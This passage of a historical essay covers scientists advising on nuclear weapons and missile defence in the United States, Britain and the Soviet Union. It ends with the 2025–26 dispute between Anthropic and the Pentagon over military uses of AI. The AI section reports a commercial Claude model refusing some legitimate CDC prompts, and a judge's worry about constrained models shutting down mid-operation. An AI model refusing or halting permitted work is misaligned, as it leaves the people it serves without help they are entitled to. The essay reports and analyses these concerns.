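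Nixon's officials and the scientists could each claim some credit for the Soviet Union's agreement to limit missile defences. The officials had defended Safeguard as a "bargaining chip", and the Soviet Union agreed while the United States was building it. The scientists had urged such an agreement since the early 1960s. Doty thought that private discussions over several years had helped change Soviet minds, and he dated the change to late 1967, before Safeguard existed.

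PSAC ended less than a year after the treaty was signed. In January 1973 Nixon accepted its members' resignations and abolished the White House science office. The director of the National Science Foundation also became science adviser. The official reason was to reduce the White House staff, but PSAC members had opposed Safeguard, and Garwin had testified against a supersonic airliner that Nixon wanted. Historians generally think this public dissent contributed to the committee's end, although the late briefing in 1969 suggests that it had already lost much of its influence. Congress restored a White House science office in 1976, but without a committee of comparable standing on nuclear weapons.

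### Teller, Woodruff and the X-ray laser

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) explored lasers, particle beams and interceptors in space. Teller, who had urged Reagan to take up missile defence, favoured the X-ray laser under development at Livermore.

A nuclear bomb powered the device. Thin metal rods around the bomb would absorb its radiation and, in the instant before the explosion destroyed them, turn part of it into narrow beams of X-rays. If each rod pointed at a different missile, one bomb might destroy many. But the laboratory first had to show that the rods produced a laser beam, then make the beam vastly brighter, and then learn to aim the rods.

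An underground test on 16 December 1983 seemed to confirm the X-ray laser effect. Six days later Teller wrote to Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, that the laser was entering its engineering phase. Roy Woodruff, who directed weapons design at Livermore, thought that phase was still years away, because the researchers had evidence of a physical effect but nothing like a weapon. He drafted a correction for Keyworth, but the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, would not let him send it.

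Teller went further on 28 December 1984 in letters to Paul Nitze, now a senior arms control adviser, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. He wrote that a single device of a more advanced version, about the size of an office desk, could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force if the missiles came within its view. This version existed only as calculations. Woodruff again drafted corrections, and Batzel again stopped them.

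The tests were also less encouraging than they had looked. Physicists at Los Alamos and Livermore came to suspect that the bomb's radiation had made part of the measuring equipment glow, which would make the laser seem brighter than it was. A test with improved instruments in December 1985 supported their suspicion. Woodruff had resigned his post that October. Livermore moved him to minor work and gave him a senior job again only after he filed a grievance and the dispute reached the newspapers in 1987. The X-ray laser programme ended in 1992 without producing a weapon.

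Nitze and McFarlane received Teller's letters ten days before arms talks in Geneva. They were not physicists, and could not tell that what the X-ray laser "could potentially" do depended on several steps that nobody had taken. Teller's admirers could point out that he wrote of what the laser might do, and that a Soviet one would have been dangerous if it was possible. In 1957 Eisenhower had heard both sides on nuclear testing, with Teller's advice in June and Rabi's case against it in October. Reagan had no PSAC, and Batzel kept Livermore's own dissent from reaching the officials Teller had written to.

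Even a working laser would have been hard to use. It would have been an easy target in orbit, so Livermore proposed launching it from submarines on warning of an attack. From 4,000 kilometres away, the laser would have to climb at least 490 kilometres for the curve of the earth not to block its line of sight to a missile at a height of 200 kilometres. An ordinary missile burned for about three minutes, so reaching that height in time was just conceivable. But engineers thought a missile could be redesigned to burn out in 50 seconds at a height of 90 kilometres. The laser would then have to climb about 740 kilometres in less than a minute, at roughly twice the speed of a satellite. It would in practice have to climb even higher, because air absorbs X-rays.

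### The physicists' study of 1987 and the bargaining argument

Bethe, Garwin and two colleagues criticised SDI in much the same terms as they had Sentinel. They wrote that the programme was unlikely ever to protect the whole nation but would cause "a major expansion of the arms race" (Bethe, Garwin and colleagues, *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, 1984).

The American Physical Society wanted a more neutral assessment, so it appointed a group led by Nicolaas Bloembergen, who had won a Nobel prize for work on lasers, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories. Some members came from weapons laboratories and the armed services, and the Pentagon gave the group classified information. The group studied only lasers and particle beams, and did not consider cost, arms control or whether a missile defence was desirable.

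The group's April 1987 report compared what each device could do with what a weapon would need. Chemical lasers needed at least a hundred times more power, and excimer lasers at least ten thousand times more. The basic physical concepts behind the X-ray laser still had to be proven. The group concluded that, even in the best circumstances, it would take a decade or more of intensive research to know whether such weapons could be effective and survive an attack.

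The office in charge of SDI called these conclusions subjective and too pessimistic. SDI's supporters could also fairly object that the group had not covered interceptor rockets, which the Pentagon by then wanted to deploy first. But the group's estimates for lasers were sound. The United States never deployed a laser or particle beam against long-range missiles.

SDI's supporters also argued that it gave the United States leverage. McFarlane valued it partly as something to trade for cuts in Soviet missiles. The defence did not have to work for this purpose, provided Soviet leaders feared that it might, and they spent much of the decade trying to stop it. But such leverage produces a bargain only if the president is willing to trade. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts if Reagan would confine SDI to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. In 1987 Gorbachev dropped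 the condition and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. This suggests that he had come to fear SDI less, though supporters could answer that the fear had brought him to negotiate in the first place.

Nitze offered a better test in February 1985. He argued that a defence was worth deploying only if it could survive attack and if adding to it cost less than adding the offensive weapons needed to overcome it. SDI never met these conditions, which Safeguard's opponents had also set in 1969, when Nitze supported Safeguard.

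### The physicists' study of 2025

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and built a small defence in Alaska and California against North Korea. It has 44 interceptors, which collide with a warhead above the atmosphere instead of exploding a nuclear charge. They have hit their targets in little more than half of their tests. The problem of telling warheads from balloon decoys, raised in 1968, remains.

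In March 2025 the American Physical Society returned to the subject in "Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense". A panel led by the physicist Frederick Lamb examined whether existing or proposed systems could stop a handful of North Korean missiles carrying simple countermeasures. It concluded that few of the main problems had been solved and many would probably remain unsolved for at least 15 years.

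Part of the study dealt with interceptors in orbit, which would attack a missile while its engines were still burning. At that stage the missile is bright and slow and has not yet released any decoys. But the engines burn for only a few minutes, and because satellites move constantly, most of them are out of range of a given launch site at any moment. An interceptor that flies at 4 kilometres a second for two minutes can reach targets within 480 kilometres, or about one seven-hundredth of the earth's surface. About 700 interceptors spread evenly around the earth would therefore keep one, on average, within reach of a given launch site.

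That calculation leaves out acceleration, gaps in coverage and spare shots. With more realistic assumptions, the panel estimated that it would take about 1,600 interceptors to counter one solid-fuel North Korean missile and about 16,000 to counter ten launched together. The United States would therefore need about 1,600 more interceptors for each missile North Korea added. Cheaper rockets and satellites reduce the price of each interceptor, but they do not change this ratio.

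### Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile defence for the whole United States, later named Golden Dome. The plan uses sensors and interceptors on the ground, in the air and in space to defend against ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles (Washington Examiner, *Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years*, 2026). In May 2025 Trump said the system would cost $175 billion and be finished in three years. General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs the programme, has since raised the figure to $185 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*.

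The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (May 2026) estimated that a system broadly meeting Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion. The nonpartisan office had to invent a design because the Pentagon had published so little about its own. It also warned that the system might still fail to stop a major attack by a country such as Russia or China.

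The two totals differ partly because they cover different periods. The Pentagon's figure covers about ten years and the budget office's covers twenty, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. That makes about $18.5 billion a year against $60 billion. Interceptors in space account for about 60 per cent of the larger total, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome missile defense system*. Without them, the budget office's design would cost about $24 billion a year, fairly close to Guetlein's figure. The most likely reason for the gap in annual cost is therefore that the Pentagon plans far fewer interceptors in space than Trump's order seems to require.

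Guetlein gave lawmakers a different explanation: outside groups "just take the cost of a legacy system and they multiply it out", whereas his office is concentrating on affordability (NPR, *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*, 2026). New manufacturers may well build interceptors more cheaply than the old ones did, but outsiders cannot check how much more cheaply without knowing how many he intends to buy and what attack they are meant to stop. Senator Jeff Merkley, who requested the estimate, called the project "a massive giveaway to defense contractors". Congress had already provided about $25 billion for missile defence in 2025, and the Pentagon has asked for $17 billion more for Golden Dome (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *CBO Tells Merkley*).

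Tom Karako, a missile defence specialist at a Washington research institute, makes a more modest case. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no system can protect the entire country all the time, so the government would rank the assets that most need protection. He is especially concerned about precise conventional weapons. Deterrence is less reliable against these because an enemy could strike important targets inside the United States with them without necessarily provoking nuclear retaliation.

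The physicists' objections are much weaker against this version. An air base may keep working if a defence stops eight of ten conventional missiles aimed at it, but two nuclear warheads would destroy it. Karako's argument, though, makes a much better case for defences around chosen sites than for thousands of interceptors in orbit, which cannot reach a cruise missile flying low through the atmosphere.

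## Advisers in Britain and the Soviet Union

When one official ignored an American adviser, the adviser could often turn to a rival service, a congressional committee or the newspapers. British advisers had fewer such outlets, and Soviet advisers had almost none.

### Blackett's case against a British bomb

Patrick Blackett, a physicist and former naval officer, had led the Admiralty's operational research during the war. In August 1945 he joined the committee that advised the new prime minister, Clement Attlee, on atomic energy. That November he argued in a memorandum that making atomic bombs would reduce British security. He thought a British programme would encourage other countries to arm and would use up scarce scientists and materials. He wanted Britain to renounce the bomb and let inspectors into its atomic plants.

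The Chiefs of Staff disagreed, believing that only a British bomb would deter an enemy from using one on Britain. Attlee noted that Blackett was a distinguished scientist writing about political and military problems on which he was "a layman". The evidence for this exchange is good because Margaret Gowing had access to the government's papers when she wrote the official history of the British programme.

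The remark was unfair to a man who had fought at Jutland and spent the Second World War analysing bombing and convoys. Blackett's predictions of how other governments would respond were guesses, but so were the Chiefs' predictions of what would deter them. Attlee shared some of Blackett's alarm. In a memorandum of 28 August 1945, quoted in The National Archives' *‘Only a bold course can save civilisation’*, he wrote that Britain and the United States were "responsible as never before for the future of the human race".

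Blackett could still reach Attlee a year later. In November 1946 he sent Attlee a paper on international control and told two other ministers that his interview with Attlee had been friendly, according to the Royal Society's catalogue entry *Correspondence with Clement Attlee*. On 8 January 1947, a small group of ministers decided to build the bomb, according to *What's the context* (2022), a government history blog. Blackett's military arguments may have been irrelevant by then, because, as *The Nuclear Certificate* argues, the British bomb was at least as much a political weapon as a military one. He kept some official work. The Centre for Scientific Archives' *Blackett Patrick Maynard Stuart* (2024) lists his papers from committees on military aircraft and guided weapons up to 1952.

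In a 1948 book, Blackett used the bombing of Germany to argue that atomic bombs alone would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Harmon Report, written by American officers, reached much the same conclusion the next year, although hydrogen bombs soon made that conclusion obsolete. In 1961 Blackett criticised the nuclear strategists, including Wohlstetter, in the magazine Encounter. He argued that wartime analysts had worked from records of real operations, whereas the strategists had no such data and assumed an enemy would attack whenever the calculations favoured it. Like Brodie at RAND, he thought the balance between the two powers was much more stable than this assumption implied.

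### How much destruction makes a society break down

Solly Zuckerman, a zoologist, had studied the effects of bombing on people. He and the physicist J. D. Bernal surveyed Hull and Birmingham after German raids and found no sign of panic in either city. In March 1942, before they had finished, Churchill's scientific adviser Lord Cherwell used some of their figures to argue that bombing could make a third of Germans homeless and break their spirit. Blackett thought Cherwell had overestimated the number of houses the bombers would destroy by a factor of six. Even a correct figure would not have shown that bombing would break the Germans' spirit, and the survey suggested that it would not.

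British officials returned to the question after the hydrogen bomb. In 1955 intelligence staff defined *breakdown* as the point at which a government can no longer ensure that people carry out its orders, either because its machinery of control has failed or because the survivors are wholly occupied with staying alive. The Joint Inter-Service Group for the Study of All-out War (JIGSAW) then tried to work out how much bombing would cause breakdown in the Soviet Union. It concluded that several hundred nuclear weapons would be needed, according to *Unacceptable Damage* (2012), a report by Scottish CND, which campaigns against British nuclear weapons.

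The Ministry of Defence never tried to buy that many. In 1962 the Joint Intelligence Committee set two lower standards for damage that the Soviet Union would find unacceptable, the destruction of five cities or of twenty, both including Moscow. Thin Pinstriped Line's *Early Cold War British Nuclear Targeting Planning* (2026) describes an earlier study, which listed dozens of cities and other sites that Britain would have to hit, many with several bombs each, to be certain of defeating the Soviet Union.

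The figures differ so much partly because JIGSAW and the intelligence committee were asking different questions. JIGSAW asked when Soviet society would stop working. Analysts could at least study that using surveys of bombed cities such as Hull and Birmingham, although no one had seen a country hit by hundreds of hydrogen bombs. The intelligence committee asked what Soviet leaders would be unwilling to lose. That figure could be much smaller, but analysts could not derive it from surveys of bombed cities.

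Cost also mattered. From the late 1960s Britain had four Polaris submarines with sixteen missiles each, and could count on having only one or two at sea. If 70 per cent of the missiles worked, hitting each of five cities with two would take about 15 missiles, which one submarine could carry. Hitting each of twenty cities with one would take about 29, or two submarines. Several hundred weapons were far more than Britain could field. Scottish CND argues that the choice of the next system, Trident, came before the damage criteria. The Navy concluded in 1977 that Trident was the best option, before any study of those criteria had begun.

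Zuckerman became the ministry's chief scientific adviser in 1960, after the breakdown studies had started, so he inherited JIGSAW. His wartime surveys had supplied some of the best evidence on how bombed cities behave, but it is less clear how much he influenced the group's calculations. His views on battlefield weapons are better recorded. Decades later he told WGBH, an American broadcaster, that he had soon realised a nuclear battle would get out of hand, and he had said much the same publicly in 1962. His view was the opposite of Oppenheimer's hope in 1951 that battle could return to the battlefield.

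In a 1979 lecture, Zuckerman accused the weapons laboratories of driving the arms race. He called their scientists "the alchemists of our times" and argued that technicians, more than commanders, thought of new weapons and then found a military need for them. The hydrogen bomb fits this description well, because Lawrence, Alvarez and Teller pressed for it before the Joint Chiefs had worked out how to use it. The description fits the thousands of weapons in SIOP-62 much less well, because they followed from targeting requirements that officers and civilians had set.

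### The Soviet warning of 1954

In March 1954 four senior Soviet physicists, including Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet bomb project, wrote an article on the danger of nuclear war. Vyacheslav Malyshev, the minister in charge of the project, helped write it and sent it to Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, on 1 April. He proposed publishing it under the names of well-known scientists who had no connection with weapons. The article and Malyshev's covering note survive in the party's archives, and Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok quote both in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994).

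The physicists wrote that defence against hydrogen bombs was practically impossible and that about a hundred of them could make life impossible everywhere on Earth. The second claim was too strong. Andrei Sakharov, who had worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb since 1948, later estimated that fallout from each megaton tested in the atmosphere would eventually kill up to 10,000 people. By that estimate, fallout from a hundred bombs of 15 megatons each, the yield of the American test that March, would kill up to 15 million people over thousands of years. Blast, fire and heavy fallout near the explosions would kill many more, but would not end all life.

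Georgy Malenkov, the head of the government, had said in a speech on 12 March that a new war would mean "the end of world civilization". Smirnov and Zubok think he may already have known what the physicists were going to say. That is possible, but he cannot have read the finished article, because it mentions an American test of 27 March. The day before he spoke, news had also broken that the first test had forced unplanned evacuations.

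The leadership refused to publish the article. Smirnov and Zubok presume that Khrushchev, Foreign Minister Molotov or both vetoed it. Malenkov had to retract his statement in April, and Khrushchev used the statement against him before removing him as head of government in February 1955. The physicists do not seem to have been punished. When the government formally rejected Eisenhower's plan for sharing peaceful atomic energy, it even used their article's argument that the plan would spread material for bombs.

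By 1956 Khrushchev had adopted much of Malenkov's position, and the party dropped its doctrine that a new world war was inevitable. Smirnov and Zubok give Kurchatov and his colleagues much of the credit. The timing fits, but Soviet leaders had other reasons to change their minds. Marshal Zhukov, the defence minister, had supervised an exercise in September 1954 in which 44,000 soldiers manoeuvred after a real atomic explosion.

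### Sakharov and the question of who decides

During the Soviet superbomb test of 22 November 1955, a collapsing ceiling killed a girl 55 kilometres away, and a soldier suffocated in a trench. At a banquet that evening, Sakharov proposed a toast that their devices should always explode "over test sites and never over cities". Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the test, answered with a joke about an old man who prays to God to harden and guide him. His wife tells him to pray only for hardness, because she can do the guiding herself. Sakharov took the joke to mean that scientists should build the bombs and leave their use to others, and later wrote that he felt "lashed by a whip". Sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing* quotes the story from his memoirs.

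Khrushchev made the same point more bluntly. On 10 July 1961 he told the weapons scientists to prepare for new tests, which would end a pause of nearly three years. Sakharov passed him a note warning that resuming tests would damage the disarmament talks and help the United States improve its weapons. At dinner Khrushchev rebuked him in front of everyone for "poking his nose where it doesn't belong". He said that politicians were the specialists in politics and that Soviet policy had to rest on strength.

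Sakharov is again the main source, and he told the story at least twice. His memoirs agree in substance with his earlier account in The New York Review of Books, where he added that Khrushchev's speech "did not reflect merely his personal position". Sakharov's warning about American weapons was nearly the mirror image of Rabi's advice to Eisenhower in 1957. Both forecasts were open to dispute, and a leader who wanted to test could easily find a physicist who disagreed.

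Sakharov obeyed, and that October his team tested a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever exploded. He then suggested using submarine-launched torpedoes to deliver such weapons against ports. The American Institute of Physics' *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker*, which also relies on his recollections, reports that the idea shocked a rear admiral. The navy did not adopt the torpedo. The episode supports Zuckerman's charge better than most, since Sakharov had invented both the weapon and a use for it.

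Designers could also shape policy without trying to. The first Soviet intercontinental missile had to carry a very heavy warhead, and Sakharov wrote that the government had set the weight based on a report he wrote in 1953. In the United States, von Neumann's forecast of a light warhead had led to a smaller missile. The large Soviet missile turned out to be useful for launching satellites, including Sputnik.

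In 1962 Sakharov failed to stop a test that he considered technically useless, even after telephoning Khrushchev. He had more success that year when he urged a minister to accept a ban that did not cover underground tests. He claimed only that this might have helped bring about the 1963 treaty, and Eisenhower had proposed a similar ban earlier.

Sakharov's advice on missile defence in 1967 is better documented, because the memorandum survives. He urged the leadership to accept an American proposal for a moratorium, arguing that a race between defences and missiles would weaken the mutual threat that kept the peace. Bonner (1999), in *Sakharov's Advice on ABM Defense*, notes that he would have allowed a small defence against one or a few missiles from an outlaw regime. He also asked to publish an article that might help Western scientists restrain their own hawks. Officials called the article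 "unsuitable for publication", according to the American Institute of Physics' *Quantum Cosmology and Personal Responsibility*.

In 1968 Sakharov included the argument in a long essay that reached the Western press in July, and he lost his access to secret work the next month. Moscow had already agreed in June to negotiate on missile defence, and his widow, Bonner, acknowledged that there was no evidence that the essay had prompted the decision. The memorandum arrived early enough to influence that decision, but there is no evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

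### Velikhov's committee

Reagan's speech of March 1983 led a group in the Soviet Academy of Sciences to form the Committee of Soviet Scientists for the Defence of Peace Against the Nuclear Threat. Its chairman, Evgeny Velikhov, was an expert on fusion and high-powered lasers. His deputies were the physicists Roald Sagdeev and Sergei Kapitsa and the military historian Andrei Kokoshin. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013) describes the committee. Von Hippel is an American physicist who worked with it, so he has first-hand knowledge of the committee but also a stake in how it is judged.

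The committee had to advise on whether the Soviet Union should copy Reagan's programme. Velikhov had led a critical review of Soviet proposals for laser defences in 1983. In 1984 a group under Sagdeev and Kokoshin recommended an "asymmetric response", in which the Soviet Union would overcome an American defence with cheaper countermeasures instead of building a defence of its own.

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, already knew Velikhov well and had taken him to London the year before. In September 1985 Gorbachev called missile defence "sheer fantasy" in an interview. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to 'Star Wars'* reported that Velikhov told reporters in December that the Soviet Union would not get involved in "any adventures" of that kind. Von Hippel writes that Gorbachev phased out most of the Soviet programmes over the next two years.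 In 1989 von Hippel visited a Soviet laser site that the Pentagon had portrayed as a threat. The most powerful laser connected to the suspect equipment produced 20 kilowatts, while the Americans were testing one of about a megawatt, fifty times as powerful.

If countermeasures were cheap, the Soviet Union had little reason to make its missile cuts depend on limits to the American SDI programme. Yet Gorbachev insisted on such limits until 1987. According to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*, he had asked his advisers in March 1986 whether they should stop being so afraid of SDI. In February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to separate missile cuts from SDI. Sakharov, newly released from exile, made the same case at a forum in Moscow that month. In Time's *Of Arms and Reforms*, he recalled that Velikhov and Kokoshin had argued at length against some of his ideas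 there. Gorbachev dropped the condition soon afterwards.

The committee probably helped persuade Gorbachev not to copy SDI, but it deserves less credit for the change in his negotiating position. Podvig (2013), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces who has studied the Soviet documents, attributes Soviet policy to a complicated process involving the armed forces, the defence industry and the political leadership.

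Velikhov had a more direct effect on the monitoring of nuclear tests. Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing in July 1985, and the Reagan administration replied that nobody could verify the halt. In 1986 Velikhov arranged for an American environmental group to set up seismographs near the main Soviet test site. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev a seismic record from Norway of a half-kiloton chemical explosion 4,000 kilometres away, made during a large earthquake. The earthquake drowned out the explosion at low frequencies, but the explosion stood out at higher ones, where the earthquake's waves were much weaker.

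Several members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, disliked letting the Americans in. Velikhov later told von Hippel that when Gorbachev asked him whether the project should go ahead, he replied "Sorry boss" and said the Americans were already there. This account relies on Velikhov's memory, but photographs and published data confirm that the stations existed.

### Access and penalties compared

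Some Soviet scientists had better access to their leaders than most of their American colleagues did. Sakharov could hand Khrushchev a note and later reach him by telephone, while the GAC seldom dealt with Truman directly. Velikhov's position resembled Killian's under Eisenhower. But if a Soviet leader said no, scientists could not appeal to the legislature, as Rathjens and Garwin appealed to Congress over Safeguard.

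The penalties also differed. Blackett lost his influence on atomic policy but kept his career, and later became president of the Royal Society. Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954, partly because of advice he had given in secret. The Soviet government was more tolerant of Sakharov's secret advice, letting him design weapons for seven more years after Khrushchev rebuked him. It was far harsher once he spoke publicly. In January 1980, after he condemned the invasion of Afghanistan, it exiled him without trial to the closed city of Gorky and kept him there for nearly seven years.

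Soviet leaders also decided when a scientist's warning could appear in print, while American scientists could publish their warnings on fallout whatever the president's policy was. The Soviet leadership suppressed Kurchatov's article in 1954, but in 1958, a few months after announcing a halt to Soviet tests, Khrushchev personally approved Sakharov's articles on deaths from fallout. Von Hippel knew that Soviet reformers were using him in a similar way, as foreign support for proposals they already favoured. In September 1988 he and other Americans suggested that the Soviet Union withdraw 1,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, and three months later Gorbachev announced that he would cut 5,000.

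## AI researchers and military decisions in 2025 and 2026

Most of the people who best understand today's leading AI systems work for the companies that sell them, to armed forces among others, whereas most of the physicists who advised Eisenhower and Gorbachev worked for governments or universities.

### Who gives the advice

In January 2026 the Pentagon merged the Defense Science Board, which had studied the Nike-X missile defence in 1966, with the newer Defense Innovation Board to form a Science, Technology and Innovation Board.

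*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the AI Futures Steering Committee, which Congress required in the annual defence law for fiscal 2026 to get advice on advanced AI. The committee has to draw up policy for systems up to and including artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead it, and most of the other members are senior officials. It has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027. At the end of June 2026, three months after the deadline for setting up the committee, there was no public evidence that the committee existed.

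The GAC also had few staff, but several of its members had helped build the atomic bomb, whereas the officials on the new committee will need others to tell them what the AI models can do.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology is the nearest successor to PSAC. The first members Trump named, in March 2026, included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen. They know the industry well, but decisions about military AI can change the value of their companies.

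Government testers have less to gain than the companies do. The UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation run their own experiments on new models, although they rely on the companies for early access. The United Nations has a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI, but the General Assembly limited its work to non-military uses. The companies are therefore the main source of knowledge about how their models would behave in military use.

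### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic makes the Claude models, which American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

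The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of what followed. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

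Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, made fairly clear that his reasons for the two limits differed in kind. He argued that today's AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to select and attack targets with no human involved, though he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, and said the Pentagon had not accepted. He objected to mass surveillance as "incompatible with democratic values". The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

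The claim about reliability is technical, and other people could test it. But Amodei's statement gave no error rates and did not say how low a rate would have to be. Even a good measurement would not settle the whole question. Suppose a soldier wrongly identifies one vehicle in 100 as hostile and a machine only one in 200. The machine errs half as often, but if it judges ten times as many vehicles, it makes five times as many mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the weapon is for and who is nearby, and Anthropic has no special knowledge of either. Amodei made a similar point in a January email to the Pentagon, writing that the company was "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in conducting operations. The Scientific Panel of 1945 had made a similar disclaimer.

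Amodei could speak as an expert about what AI can extract from scattered records, but not about how much privacy Americans should have. He was proposing a limit on surveillance that Congress had not enacted.

The Pentagon mainly argued that it, rather than its vendors, should decide how it uses AI. In a meeting with Anthropic, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. In a memorandum on 9 January, he had already required "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts and written that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well a model does what people intend). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's policies, makes the case more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He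 accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses once the armed forces depend on its product.

That is a serious objection, because a commander cannot renegotiate a contract during a battle. According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that officers could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two limits. Few armed forces would accept that arrangement. But the promise to use Claude lawfully did not answer Amodei's concern, because current American policy does not clearly forbid the weapons he had in mind. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can satisfy by deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates alone.

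### The courts divide

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. His formal letter a few days later was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Michael set out the department's technical reasons in a four-page memorandum. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in San Francisco, compared those reasons with the evidence.

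| The Pentagon's concern | What the evidence in Lin's court showed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation | The company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it |
| Claude might contain hidden biases or back doors | The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new model before use, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other such models |
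| Anthropic wanted to approve operations | Nothing beyond the two limits and the offer of exceptions to them |
| An executive questioned Claude's use in an operation | Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object |

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. She noted that days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". Later that spring the government was discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Lin thought none of this was consistent with a real fear of sabotage, but she held that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

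On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the charge of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. Both rulings can stand for now because Hegseth had designated the company under two different laws and each court dealt with one.

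Katsas's concern is more plausible than the theory of a back door. A model trained to refuse some requests may unexpectedly refuse others. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Testing can find many such refusals but not all. But the concern applies to every company that trains its models to refuse harmful requests, so it is a better reason for thorough testing than for singling out Anthropic.

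The Pentagon had no common standard for such testing. Basumallik and colleagues report that the defence law gives officials until June 2027 to write one and until January 2028 to assess the major systems already in use. The two sides were therefore arguing about reliability more than a year before the standard was due.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In November the court had not decided whether to do so. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

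The refusal did not keep AI out of the Pentagon. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own agreement within hours of the announcement (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). But some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, signed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

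### Human control over nuclear weapons

Governments have made separate promises about AI and nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

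In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the draft would not stop planners from using AI to choose nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a separate bill that would prohibit that use as well.

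The omission matters because a president chooses among options other people have prepared, based on warnings other people have interpreted. If software does this work, it can influence the decision even though the president still makes it.

For example, suppose a warning system produces one false alarm a year and the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 a year. Even if the system never misses an attack, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Now suppose officers check each alarm against a separate set of sensors that always confirms a real attack and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100. About one confirmed alarm in eleven is then real, which is a large improvement but still far too few to justify retaliation. If the officers see only a summary written by the first system, their check adds nothing, even though a human is still in the loop. The promise to keep a human in the loop is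 therefore most useful when the people have independent evidence and time to examine it, which was also Wohlstetter's reason for wanting forces that could survive an attack.

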